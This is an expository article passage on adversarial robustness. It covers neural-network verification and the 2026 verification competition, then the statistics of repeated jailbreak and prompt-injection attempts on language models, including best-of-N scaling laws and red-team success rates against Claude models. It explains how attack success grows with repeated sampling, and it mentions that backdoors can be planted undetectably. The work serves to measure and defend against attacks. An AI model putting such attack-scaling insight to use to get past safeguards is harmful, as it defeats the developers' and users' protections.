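Researchers disagree about why adversarial examples exist, and their explanations give different answers to this question.

If high-dimensional geometry is the cause, average performance matters when testers measure it under noise. Errors lie close to an image because noise still causes some errors, and making classifiers more robust to noise moves those errors farther away. But lowering the error rate at a fixed noise level moves them very little, so the gap between typical and worst-case performance would close only if classifiers came to tolerate much stronger noise. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images stay recognizable under stronger noise, so higher resolution may help. The geometric account does not apply to Go, where an attacker chooses among legal moves and cannot make tiny changes to the board.

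A second explanation is that networks rely on patterns that predict the label but are easy to alter. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues tested this by changing training pictures slightly so that a network assigned them a wrong label, then recording that label as the correct one. To a person, the pictures looked mislabelled. A new network trained only on these pictures still classified ordinary photographs far better than chance, so the small changes must have contained useful information.

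On this view, average progress could widen the gap, since a network loses accuracy when it stops using fragile patterns. Consistent with this, Bunzel found that robust ImageNet models are on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary models of the same design. Yet the robust models' mean accuracy on unaltered pictures rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those from 2024, so part of the accuracy loss came from immature methods. Tseng and colleagues add that Go has no basic conflict between playing well and playing robustly, because a perfect player would have no weakness to exploit. KataGo's failures therefore need another explanation.

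The cause may be a lack of data. Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues showed in 2018 that, in a simple mathematical model, an accurate classifier can be learned from a single example, while a robust one needs a number of examples that grows roughly with the square root of the dimension. If so, more data would close the gap, but only long after average accuracy had stopped improving. KataGo's developer gives a similar explanation for that program, except that it lacks a particular kind of data. More ordinary games would supply little of it. Even targeted examples have not been enough so far, since the hardened programs trained on many rings and still failed on new variants that people find no harder than the old ones.

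The most pessimistic possibility is that robust classifiers exist and the data are sufficient to identify them, but finding them takes too much computation. In 2018, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues constructed artificial tasks of this kind, in which an accurate classifier is easy to learn but no efficient algorithm from a broad class can learn a robust one. Neither better average performance nor more data would help in such a task. Nobody has shown that recognizing photographs or playing Go is one, and novices easily learn to defend a ring in Go, which suggests that at least this weakness can be fixed without much computation.

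## Proving neural networks robust: the 2026 verification competition

Randomized smoothing treats a network as a black box, whereas a *verifier* analyses the network's arithmetic. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs. In many networks it then applies a *ReLU*, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

A verification problem consists of a network, a set S of inputs and a requirement on the outputs. The task is to determine whether any input in S produces an output that violates the requirement. For an image classifier, S might contain every picture whose pixel values differ from those of a given photograph by at most 1 step out of 255, and the requirement would be that the correct label keeps the highest score.

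Proving robustness would be easy without ReLUs. A network made only of weighted sums is equivalent to a single weighted sum, so its worst case over a box can be calculated directly, as for a linear constraint in robust optimization.

### A logic formula written as a network

To see how ReLUs make the problem hard, take a formula with three variables and two clauses: "x₁ is true, or x₂ is true, or x₃ is true" and "x₁ is false, or x₂ is true, or x₃ is false". Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false, and give each clause a unit that detects when it fails:

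h₁ = ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1)

If each input is 0 or 1, h₁ equals 1 when all three variables are false, and h₂ equals 1 when only x₂ is false. Each is 0 otherwise. The output y₁ = 1 − h₁ − h₂ therefore equals 1 exactly when the assignment satisfies both clauses.

But the inputs can also be fractions. Setting every variable to 0.5 makes both units zero, and would do so for any clause with three variables. A second output rules this out. For each variable, it adds up

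ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1),

which is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. Call the total y₂, and require that no input between 0 and 1 gives both y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0. A violation of this requirement is a satisfying assignment, and a proof that there is no violation is a refutation of the formula.

The same recipe works for any 3-SAT formula, using one hidden unit per clause and two per variable. Finding violations in ReLU networks is therefore NP-hard, even with a single hidden layer.

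The SAT ReLU benchmark in VNN-COMP, the yearly International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, tests verifiers on networks built from 100 random formulas with 2 to 100 variables, half of them satisfiable. The right answers are known in advance, so the benchmark can expose bugs in the verifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that four of the 13 tools solved all 100 problems, and the winning tool usually needed less than a second for each. Two other tools found satisfying assignments for all 50 satisfiable formulas but could not refute any of the unsatisfiable ones. The best tools could solve these small instances easily even though the general problem is NP-hard, but weaker tools had much more trouble proving that no satisfying assignment existed than finding one.

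### Bounds and branches

Most leading verifiers combine two ideas, bound propagation and branch-and-bound. A network with two hidden units is enough to show both. Let the input x lie between −4 and 4, and let

a = ReLU(x), b = ReLU(x + 2), y = a − b.

The requirement is that y never exceeds 0.5.

1. **Intervals.** Over this range, a lies between 0 and 4, and b between 0 and 6. So y is at most 4. This bound is too loose, because a = 4 and b = 0 never occur for the same x.
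2. **Lines.** Bounds that depend on x keep track of this connection. Over the whole range, a is at most x/2 + 2 and b is at least x/2 + 1. Subtracting gives y ≤ 1, which is better but still not enough.
3. **Branching.** Split the range at x = 0, where a switches on. If x is at least 0, then a = x and b = x + 2, so y = −2. If x is negative, then a = 0 and y = −b, which is at most 0. The requirement holds in both branches.

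The line below b in the second step could have any slope between 0 and 1. A slope of 0 would give y ≤ 4 and a slope of 1 would give y ≤ 2, so one half is the best choice here. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, uses gradient ascent to search for the best slopes throughout a network.

A unit is *unstable* if its input can be either positive or negative within S. Splitting on k unstable units can produce up to 2^k branches. A verifier discards a branch once its bounds prove that the requirement holds there, so tight bounds can avoid much of the splitting. A large margin also helps. If the requirement had been y ≤ 1.5, the second step would have been enough to prove it.

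### Results of the 2026 competition

Each instance consists of a network, a property to check and a time limit, often a minute or two. A tool earns 10 points for proving the property or finding a violation, earns nothing if it reaches no answer, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The organizers run all the tools on rented machines of equal cost. If two tools give conflicting answers, the one that reports a violation must produce the input that causes it, which the organizers run through the network.

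The competition has grown quickly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reported eight teams and 16 benchmarks in the main track. The 2026 main track had 13 tools, 24 benchmarks and 3,373 instances. α,β-CROWN won in both years. Vibecheck came second in 2026. Researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

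α,β-CROWN settled 94% of the instances in the main track:

| Benchmark | Instances | Proved | Disproved | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thirteen benchmarks solved completely | 2,166 | 1,298 | 868 | 0 |
| Indoor objects seen by a moving camera | 100 | 93 | 6 | 1 (1%) |
| Power grid | 69 | 62 | 6 | 1 (1%) |
| SoundnessBench | 60 | 14 | 45 | 1 (2%) |
| Image generators | 21 | 8 | 12 | 1 (5%) |
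| Object detection | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 (8%) |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 (12%) |
| CORA (small image classifiers) | 180 | 25 | 127 | 28 (16%) |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 (20%) |
| Traffic signs | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 (20%) |
| Networks trained to be provable | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 (37%) |
| Vision transformers | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 (39%) |
| All | 3,373 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 209 (6%) |

These shares are weak evidence about networks in general, because the people who propose benchmarks choose how hard to make them. For the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet sets, for example, they left out pictures that a simple method could prove safe.

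Verification has become much faster on some older problems. ACAS Xu is a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Verifying its properties originally took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026 three tools settled all 186 instances within a limit of about two minutes per instance, and α,β-CROWN typically took about two seconds.

The networks range from a few hundred parameters to the 138 million of VGG16, an image classifier. The 18 VGG16 properties cover changes to anything from a single pixel to the whole picture. α,β-CROWN proved all of them, 15 in under half a minute each and the other three in about 18 minutes each. So a large network can be verifiable, at least for some sets of inputs.

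The traffic-sign networks label between 82% and 96% of German test signs correctly, yet no tool proved any of the 45 properties, and α,β-CROWN disproved 36 of them.

A deliberately simple entry, SuperSimple, shows how much easier it was to find violations than to prove there were none. It runs a standard gradient attack and then tries bound propagation without branching. It found 1,007 violations, 85% as many as the winner, but only 544 proofs, 27% as many. Part of this gap comes from benchmarks that had already excluded easy proofs.

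### Pictures that resist both attack and proof

The vision transformer benchmark comes closest to the situation of a tester who has found no failures but cannot guarantee that there are none. Its two networks are transformers, the type behind current language models, and they classify CIFAR-10 pictures. They have only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and two or three layers, and they label about 60% of ordinary test pictures correctly.

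The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the benchmark, attacked each test picture from 1,000 random starting points, changing each pixel value by at most 1 step out of 255. They discarded the pictures for which the attack found a violation and those that a simple bound-propagation method could prove safe. They then picked 100 of the remaining pictures for each network.

No tool found a violation in any of these 200 instances. α,β-CROWN proved 123 and ran out of time on the other 77, although the limit was 100 seconds and the networks are tiny by modern standards. The next three tools proved 111, 70 and 63.

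But another tool, ACT, reported all 200 as proved, in about a second each. No one has shown any of these answers to be wrong, and ACT received full marks for them, but there are reasons for caution. On the CIFAR-100 benchmark ACT proved only 35 properties, against 127 for the winner, and on two other benchmarks the organizers penalized it for ten incorrect answers. The transformer benchmark is also poorly suited to catching a false proof, since it leaves out the pictures with known violations. The competition does not yet require proofs that a separate program can check, though the organizers hope it eventually will.

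The benchmark does not show that guarantees are hardest where behaviour looks best, because its selection rule removes pictures that fail the attack and pictures that are easy to prove robust. Pictures that fail the attack tend to have violations close by, while those that are easy to prove robust tend to have a large margin. The remaining pictures probably have margins too small for loose bounds to prove them robust. The unfiltered test set would also contain pictures that pass every attack and are easy to prove robust.

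### Violations that attacks miss

Nobody knows whether the unproved vision transformer instances contain violations. SoundnessBench does contain violations, planted where standard attacks are unlikely to find them. Its networks have about 1.7 million parameters.

α,β-CROWN found violations in 45 of the 60 instances. SuperSimple's gradient attack found none, so a tester who relied on it would have had a clean record on networks that are mostly faulty. Other tools fared better but still missed many:

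| Tool | Violations found | Properties proved |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 45 | 14 |
| Vibecheck | 39 | 14 |
| n2v | 14 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 13 | 14 |
| PyRAT | 7 | 14 |
| SuperSimple | 0 | 11 |
| CORA | 0 | 14 |

On these networks, proving a property was often easier than finding a violation. α,β-CROWN completed most of its proofs in less than a second but took at least 20 seconds to find each violation. CORA proved 14 properties and found no violations. A tester whose attacks keep failing might therefore do better to try for a proof, since even a failed proof can point to suspicious instances.

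A network can be proved robust only if the verifier is able to analyze it. Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that whoever trains a network can plant a flaw that no efficient test will detect.

### The same behaviour, but harder to prove

One network may be much harder to verify than another even if both give the same output for every input and therefore have the same violations, margin and test results.

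The ReluSplitter benchmark relies on this. Its software takes a network and a property and rewrites the network so that it computes the same function but has more unstable units. A hand-made example shows why this hurts. Suppose a unit's input z always lies between 1 and 5. The ReLU then never does anything, and the verifier knows that the output is exactly z. But the output can also be written as

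ReLU(z − 3) − ReLU(3 − z) + 3.

This also equals z, but both ReLUs are now unstable. The method of lines can only bound the result between z − 1 and z + 1. The rewriting has introduced an error of up to 1 into the bounds without changing the function. In a large network, many such errors can add up, and removing them takes extra branches.

The benchmark mixes original and rewritten networks. Of its 120 properties, 96 are true. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved all 96, while NeuralSAT proved 84, PyRAT 70, SuperSimple 28 and n2v 9. These totals combine both kinds of network, so they don't measure how much harder the rewriting alone makes the proofs. But they show that the best current tools can undo the rewriting's effect on networks with up to 625,000 parameters.

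The difficulty of proving a guarantee therefore can't depend only on a network's behaviour. No behavioural test could tell the two versions of a network apart, even if one is much harder to verify. Designers can take advantage of this by choosing a form that is easy to verify.

### Networks trained to be provable

Researchers can include verification in training. For each training picture, a computer propagates intervals through the network, as in the first step of the two-unit example, and adjusts the weights so that the correct label scores highest even in the worst case. Intervals alone make training very conservative, so researchers usually combine them with ordinary adversarial examples.

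Konstantin Kaulen trained six networks in this way for the 2026 competition and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test pictures for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture. *Certified accuracy* is the share of pictures that a network labels correctly and a verifier proves safe. For changes of up to 2 steps per pixel value on CIFAR-10, the standard-width network had 83.5% ordinary accuracy and 66.0% certified accuracy. For changes of up to 8 steps, these fell to 57.2% and 35.5%. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 models reach 99.5%, so training for provability lowers ordinary accuracy by 16 points in the first case and 42 in the second.

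Even these networks can be slow to verify. Across all six, 2,994 of the 60,000 runs reached the time limit without an answer, using about 35 days of computing in total.

In two of the networks, better behaviour seems to go with guarantees that are harder to prove. At 2 steps on CIFAR-10, a wider network was more accurate than the standard one, 85.4% against 83.5%, but its certified accuracy was lower, 60.3% against 66.0%. The verifier ran out of time on 14.3% of the pictures for the wider network, compared with 6.6% for the standard one. If all the undecided pictures were safe, the wider network would be more robust, at 74.6% against 72.6%. Its lower certified accuracy may therefore reflect the limits of the verifier rather than weaker robustness.

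Size is the obvious confounder, as it was for random formulas. The pattern is also inconsistent. At 8 steps, the wider network had slightly higher ordinary accuracy and slightly lower certified accuracy, but it timed out no more often. On TinyImageNet, widening the network improved both ordinary and certified accuracy but also led to more timeouts.

### Networks that cannot stretch distances

The other approach makes branching unnecessary. Suppose a classifier chooses between two labels according to whether a score f(x) is positive or negative, and suppose the score changes by at most K per unit of distance. The label then can't change within a distance of

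|f(x)| / K.

A number K with this property is called a *Lipschitz bound*. With more than two labels, the same argument applies to the predicted label paired with each other label.

Multiplying the layers' separate bounds usually gives far too large a K. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next does the reverse. Each layer can double a distance, so the product of their bounds is 4, but together they change nothing, so the true value is 1. After ten such pairs, the product is about a million, and the certified distance is about a million times too small.

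The remedy is to use layers that preserve distances. Hu and colleagues built LipNeXt from orthogonal matrices, which only rotate or reflect, together with shifts of image features and a function that takes the absolute value of some coordinates. None of these operations can increase a distance, so K is 1 for the whole network.

Keeping matrices orthogonal during training had been expensive, which limited most earlier networks of this kind to modest sizes. LipNeXt's training method moves each matrix directly within the set of orthogonal ones, at a cost of at most five extra matrix multiplications per update. The results depend strongly on the distance to certify, measured here over the whole picture with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1:

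| Parameters | Pictures | Certified distance | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 million | CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| 512 million | CIFAR-10 | 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| 2 billion | ImageNet | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| 2 billion | ImageNet | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The best ordinary ImageNet model is 91.0% accurate. A model with a guarantee at a distance of 0.14 is 34 points less accurate on ordinary pictures, and one with a guarantee at a distance of 1 is 50 points less accurate. Randomized smoothing certified more pictures at a distance of 1 (37%), but it needed many runs per picture and its guarantees were not completely certain.

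In this design, widening the network improved both its behaviour and its guarantees. On a 400-category subset of ImageNet, quadrupling the width raised ordinary accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7% and certified accuracy at a distance of 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. As in robust optimization, the designers obtained the guarantee mainly by giving up performance, not by spending more time on checking. It is unclear how far scaling can reduce that loss, since even a network with two billion parameters still has a large gap on ImageNet.

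### The distance to language models

GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 175 billion parameters, more than two million times as many as the larger of the two vision transformers on which verifiers left dozens of instances unsolved. LipNeXt is closer to GPT-3 in scale, but it doesn't use *attention*, the operation by which a transformer combines information from different parts of its input. Hu and colleagues left attention out because it has no straightforward Lipschitz bound.

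The network a verifier analyses also differs from the software that runs. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) argues that existing techniques therefore can't certify that the software is free of faults. It provides 912 test problems for verifying the code, with networks of up to 170,000 parameters.

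Faster verifiers would help with larger networks, but not with requirements that nobody has formally defined. "The correct label keeps the highest score" is a statement about numbers, but "the model never gives a harmful answer" is not, because nobody has written down a formula that separates harmful answers from harmless ones. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) deliberately calls what current tools check "properties" rather than "specifications". The competition's new input language, VNN-LIB 2.0, can express more properties, including comparisons between several networks, but it doesn't supply a definition of harm.

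A second network could judge a language model's outputs, much as one does in the competition's image-generator benchmark. The generator should draw a vehicle at a requested distance. No formula defines how far away a drawn vehicle looks, so a second network estimates the distance, and the verifier checks both networks as one. A proof shows that the estimate stays within the permitted range, but the picture could still look wrong to a person. A language model verified this way would be proved safe only according to the second network, which might misjudge some outputs.

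The benchmark closest to a chatbot, safeNLP, uses sentences in which a user asks whether the system is human or asks for medical advice. Its proposers generated variants of each sentence by changing letters and words and by paraphrasing. They converted every variant into a list of 30 numbers and drew the smallest box that contained them all. A small classifier, with about 4,000 parameters, must give every point in the box the same label.

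α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 instances, proving 418 and disproving 662. But a violation here is a list of 30 numbers, which may not correspond to any sentence, and a paraphrase that nobody generated can fall outside the box. The proofs also don't cover the larger network that turns sentences into numbers. The proposers suggest using verified classifiers as filters in front of a larger system, where they could guarantee how the filter treats certain regions of its input, but not what the larger system says in reply.

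## Repeated jailbreak attempts on language models

Because nobody has a formula for a harmful answer, developers mostly sample a language model's answers to check whether it refuses what it should. A *jailbreak* gets a model to fulfil a request that its developers trained it to refuse. Models usually pick their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 forbidden requests, without disguising them, to a small version of the open model Llama 2. On a single try, the model fulfilled none of them. When they sent each request 100 times, an automated judge found at least one forbidden answer for half of the requests.

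Let p be the chance that one attempt at a given request succeeds. If attempts are independent, N of them all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. Call a request *broken* once any attempt at it has succeeded. The *attack success rate after N attempts* is the expected share of broken requests:

attack success rate after N attempts = 1 − average of (1 − p)^N.

The average runs over requests, and p can differ greatly from one to the next.

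Suppose two models both fail on 1% of single attempts. In the first, every request has p = 1%, so nearly all requests break within 1,000 attempts. In the second, 1% of requests always succeed and the rest never do, so the rate stays at 1% however long the attacker keeps trying. Many other models lie between these two:

| How p varies between requests | 1 attempt | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
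| Always 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | 99.996% | 100% |
| Evenly spread from 0 to 2% | 1% | 9% | 57% | 95% | 99.5% |
| Half below 0.006%, a few far above 1% | 1% | 7% | 22% | 37% | 50% |
| 1% of requests at 100%, the rest at 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

A tester who tries each of 1,000 requests once will see about ten successes in every row. Retrying those ten distinguishes the first row from the last, because all ten will succeed again in the last row and probably none will in the first. But the tester still learns little about the other 990 requests, and the success rate after many attempts depends on them.

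In real models, the chance that an attack succeeds also varies widely from case to case. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for *prompt injection*, in which the forbidden instruction is hidden in material the model reads, such as a web page. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success in every case, the last two figures would be 38% and 99%. The result for ten attempts is close to that prediction, but the result for 100 is far below it, which shows that many cases were much harder to attack.

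### Why the average follows a power law

If each attempt on a request succeeds with probability p, the chance that the request is still unbroken after N attempts shrinks exponentially, roughly like e^(−pN). Averaged over many requests, however, the unbroken share often shrinks much more slowly, following a *power law* N^(−b) for some constant b. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) traced this power law to the requests with the smallest p.

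Suppose that near zero the density of p across requests is about C × p^(b−1), where C and b are positive constants. A smaller b means more requests with a tiny p. After many attempts, nearly all requests with p well above 1/N are broken, so only the density near zero still matters. The unbroken share is then about

∫ C p^(b−1) e^(−pN) dp = C × Γ(b) × N^(−b).

Substituting t = pN gives the right-hand side, because it pulls out the factor N^(−b) and leaves an integral that does not depend on N, the gamma function Γ(b). Making ten times as many attempts therefore divides the unbroken share by 10^b. In the second row of the table, the density is 50 between 0 and 0.02, so b = 1 and the unbroken share is about 50/N, or 5% after 1,000 attempts and 0.5% after 10,000. In the third row, b is 0.1, so making ten times as many attempts breaks only a fifth of the remaining requests.

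Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse. If the average follows a power law with exponent b, then under mild conditions the density near zero must have this form. They state both results for the negative logarithm of the success rate, which nearly equals the unbroken share once that share is small. They tested the account on existing data for seven models and 159 requests from HarmBench, a public list of forbidden requests. Success on each request grew as the exponential formula predicts. Six of the models, including versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o, had enough requests with a tiny p to produce a power law. The seventh, Llama 3 8B, had too few. Attackers broke every request on that model within the budget, and its unbroken share fell faster than any power law.

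### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

An attacker with a script can make thousands of attempts, which is expensive for a tester to copy on every request. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, tried to predict the result from a smaller test. The team, from Microsoft and the University of Rochester, assumed that p follows a Beta distribution. This is a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β, and its density near zero has the form that produces a power law, with b = α. For large N it gives

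attack success rate after N attempts ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × N^(−α).

The third row of the table is the case α = 0.1, β = 9.9.

To apply the method, a tester makes n attempts at each request, counts the successes, and finds the α and β that make those counts most likely. The version that worked best then starts from the measured result at n and uses only α:

unbroken share after N attempts = unbroken share after n attempts × (n/N)^α.

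If 40% of requests are unbroken after 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the prediction for 1,000 attempts is 40% × 0.1^0.4, or 16%.

Feng and colleagues tested this on the same 159 HarmBench requests, with three kinds of attack, two models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B) and two automated judges. From 100 attempts per request, they used the Beta method to predict the success rate after 1,000, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points and a worst error of about six. The obvious method, which puts each request's observed success rate into (1 − p)^N, had an average error of 12.04 points. It treats a request with no successes in 100 attempts as unbreakable, when p might well be 0.5%. In one combination of attack, model and judge, the true rate was 92.6%, while the Beta method predicted 89.4% and the obvious method 77.2%.

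That is good accuracy for a tenfold extrapolation. But the parameters describe only one list of requests, one attack and one judge, and Feng and colleagues warn that a different list could change them.

They also found that the ranking of attacks can reverse with repeated attempts, so defenders who rely on first-attempt results may prioritize the wrong attack. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack did worse than another on the first attempt but overtook it by the fifteenth. After 1,000 attempts, it had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the other.

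### The dispute about large numbers of attempts

Researchers disagree about the shape of the curve further out. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, found a power law when they sent requests without adversarial text. When they added text designed to weaken the model's refusals, the unbroken share fell faster, roughly as

C × N^(−ν) × e^(−μN).

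The power-law factor dominates at first and the exponential one later, a change they call a polynomial-exponential crossover.

The proposed explanation depends on the hardest request, the one with the lowest chance p of success per attempt. If some requests have p arbitrarily close to zero, μ = 0 and the power law continues indefinitely. But if the added text raises the hardest request to p = 0.1%, the share of requests still unbroken after N attempts is multiplied by an extra factor of 0.999^N. This factor is hardly noticeable after 100 attempts, when it is 0.9, but it falls to 0.37 after 1,000 and 0.00005 after 10,000.

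To explain why added text might do this, the researchers modelled text generation with a relative of the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick spin glass. Each answer is a list of +1s and −1s. Its score is a sum of products of several entries, with random weights set by the request, and sampling favours lists with high scores. These lists form clusters, some of which the researchers label unsafe. Adversarial text acts like a magnetic field that pulls sampling towards the unsafe clusters. Under a weak field, some requests remain almost perfectly safe, which gives the power law. Under a strong field, every request keeps some minimum chance of an unsafe answer, which gives the exponential.

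This shows that such a mechanism could produce both curves, but whether language models work this way remains open. The experiments used Llama and OLMo models, with a 7-billion-parameter model as judge. The abstract of *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* describes the behaviour as "qualitatively consistent" for models from 3 to 70 billion parameters, a weaker claim than a measured fit. A stronger GPT model still followed the power law under attack.

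Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes both the power law and the crossover. His model borrows the physics of particles that escape over a barrier. Each attempt sends a random variation of the request, and the chance of an unsafe answer is

p = e^(−(A + h/T)), or 1 if that is smaller.

Here A is a baseline barrier that depends on the request, h is an extra barrier that depends on both the request and the variation, and T is the *temperature*, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. A follows a bell curve across requests. Averaging over variations gives each request an effective barrier E, with p = e^(−E), and E also roughly follows a bell curve.

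After N attempts, the requests still unbroken are mostly those with E above ln N. Each tenfold increase in N moves this cutoff 2.3 units further into the tail of the bell curve, so the share of requests beyond it shrinks by a larger factor each time. Biroli fitted an average E of 4.40 and a standard deviation of 1.76 to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model. Those values leave about 77% of requests unbroken after 10 attempts, 37% after 100, 7% after 1,000 and 0.4% after 10,000. A power law would divide the share by the same number at each step, but here the divisors are about 2, 5 and 17. Extending the curve from 100 attempts as a power law with the same slope would give about 4% unbroken after 10,000, nine times the fitted share, and so would overestimate the system's safety in this case.

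Biroli tested five language models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. He used 400 requests from AdvBench, another public list, for the two main models and 100 for the others. For the main two, he fitted each formula to the results of 100 variations of each request and compared its predictions with a separate run of 10,000 variations. Across three ways of judging the answers, the barrier model's predictions of the unbroken share were typically off by a factor of at most 1.2. The Beta distribution was off by a factor of 1.3 to nearly 2, and a plain power law by 1.4 to 20. When he fitted the barrier model on half of the requests, it also predicted the other half better than the Beta distribution did.

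The fit is impressive, but the forecast required a lot of sampling. To predict a run of 10,000 answers, Biroli sampled 300 answers to each of the 100 variations, or 30,000 answers per request. Feng and colleagues used 100 answers per request.

Biroli attributes the crossover to the length of the list. Any finite list has a hardest request, and once N is well above 1/p for that request, it accounts for nearly all of the remaining average. The average then shrinks exponentially, whatever the shape of the curve for requests in general. On the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, his more lenient judge counted at least 90 successes in 10,000 attempts for each of the 400 requests, so the hardest had a p of about 1%. The measured curve departed from the barrier model's curve at around 100 attempts or a little later. When Biroli drew random subsets of the 400 requests, the curves for smaller subsets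 departed earlier, as expected if the list's length is the cause.

The two sides agree on most of the mathematics. Both derive the exponential from a smallest p above zero, but they disagree about whether that minimum is a property of the model under attack or of the list of requests. Testing a longer list would help to decide. If the crossover moves to larger N as the list grows, the list is responsible. If it doesn't move, the minimum belongs to the model, as Halder and colleagues argue. Biroli ran a test of this kind with subsets of the list, but he used random variations of requests, not the optimized text that produced the crossover, and he says that his model does not describe attacks that improve through repeated search. He claims only that the crossover is "consistent with" a finite list. The other observations fit either view. Adversarial text raises p, which brings 1/p for the hardest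 request into the range of N that the experiment covers. For a stronger model, 1/p may lie beyond that range.

### What a flat curve can show

In Biroli's model, a language model's failure rate on first attempts can be a very misleading guide to how well it resists repeated ones. For example, two language models might both have barriers that average 6, but with standard deviations of 0.5 and 2. The first fails on about 0.3% of single attempts and the second on about 1.7%, so the first looks six times better. But after 10,000 attempts per request, the first has resisted every attempt on fewer than one in 10,000 requests, compared with 5% for the second. The wider spread makes some requests easy to jailbreak and a few very hard.

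The success rate of repeated jailbreak attempts sometimes stops rising. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, for Llama 2 with one of several added defences, the rate rises from 40.7% after 1,200 attempts to 56.9% after 3,600, 57.8% after 4,800 and 58.0% after 6,000, then stays at 58.0% up to 7,200. This plateau does not prove that the remaining 42% are safe from the attack.

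A true plateau requires some requests to have p exactly equal to zero. Feng and colleagues allow for this in their formula by letting a share π of requests be unbreakable, so the curve levels off at 1 − π. They mention filters and output constraints as possible causes. Sampling alone rarely makes p zero, because a model that samples from its full vocabulary gives every possible answer a nonzero probability.

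The flat curve is evidence against some values of p, but not against very small ones. If the remaining 42% of requests all had p = 0.01%, another 3,600 attempts would break about 30% of them, and the curve would visibly rise. If they all had p = 0.0001%, the same number of attempts would break only 0.4% of them and the curve would look flat, even though five million attempts would break more than 99%. For a single request that has survived 7,200 attempts, the rule of three allows a p of up to 0.04%. More attempts lower that limit but never bring it to zero, so no finite number of attempts can prove that a plateau is real.

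Failures also take more attempts to find as a model improves. When the probability p of a failure is near one in a million, detecting one takes on the order of a million attempts at each request. As with the 60-bit program, this difficulty comes from the rarity of failures, so it limits only testers who rely on sampling.

### Judges and independent attempts

Every curve so far depends on an automated judge, and repeated attempts magnify the effect of its mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, a model that never gives a harmful answer will have a measured attack success rate of 63% after 1,000 attempts and 99% after 5,000. At high numbers of attempts, the curve may therefore reflect the judge's errors more than the model's behavior.

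Real judges do much worse than that. In Biroli's main experiment, one judge flagged 4.4% of answers as harmful, while a stricter one flagged 0.3% of the same answers. In a blind check, people considered 14% of the first judge's flagged answers harmful, against 79% of the second's. His main curves therefore count mostly harmless answers. The barrier model fitted the stricter judge's results just as well, so the curves may still have the right shape, but their levels can't be treated as rates of harm. When both judges had to agree, up to 43 of the 400 requests had no successful jailbreak, although the lenient judge alone had found successes on all 400 for at least one model.

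Nguyen and colleagues ran into the same problem. The 100 repetitions succeeded on half of the requests according to one judge and on all of them according to another, which only checks that an answer contains no standard refusal phrase. For one of their attacks, the two judges gave average success rates of 2.7% and 96.0%. The researchers read 50 of the answers that this attack had produced from one model, and 31 restated the request instead of fulfilling it.

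The formulas also assume that attempts are independent, which suits a script that keeps drawing random variations. A person who learns from each refusal may need far fewer attempts, and a provider that blocks accounts after repeated refusals may prevent most attempts. In either case p changes between attempts, so a curve fitted to independent attempts can be too low or too high. The models in the detailed fits are also small by 2026 standards.

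### Measurements on frontier models

For the strongest models, outsiders have mostly measured success per attempt. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) made roughly 50,000 attempts against each of two Claude models, using disguises that did not adapt to the model's replies. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judges voted that it was. Against Fable 5, 17 attempts (0.04%) succeeded, and against Opus 4.8, 80 did (0.17%).

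A one-shot attack based on persuasion succeeded in 0.42% of attempts on Fable 5, 3.00% on Opus 4.8 and 7.63% on the newer Fable 5.1. These rates show strong resistance, but only to this kind of attack. Attacks that adapted to the model's replies did best against Fable 5 and Opus 4.8.

The study's success rates are per attempt, not per request, so they don't show which row of the table applies. If Fable 5's 0.04% rate applies equally to every request, 1,000 attempts per request would break about a third of the requests, and 10,000 would break 98%. If the 17 successes came from a handful of weak requests, the rest might withstand many more attempts.

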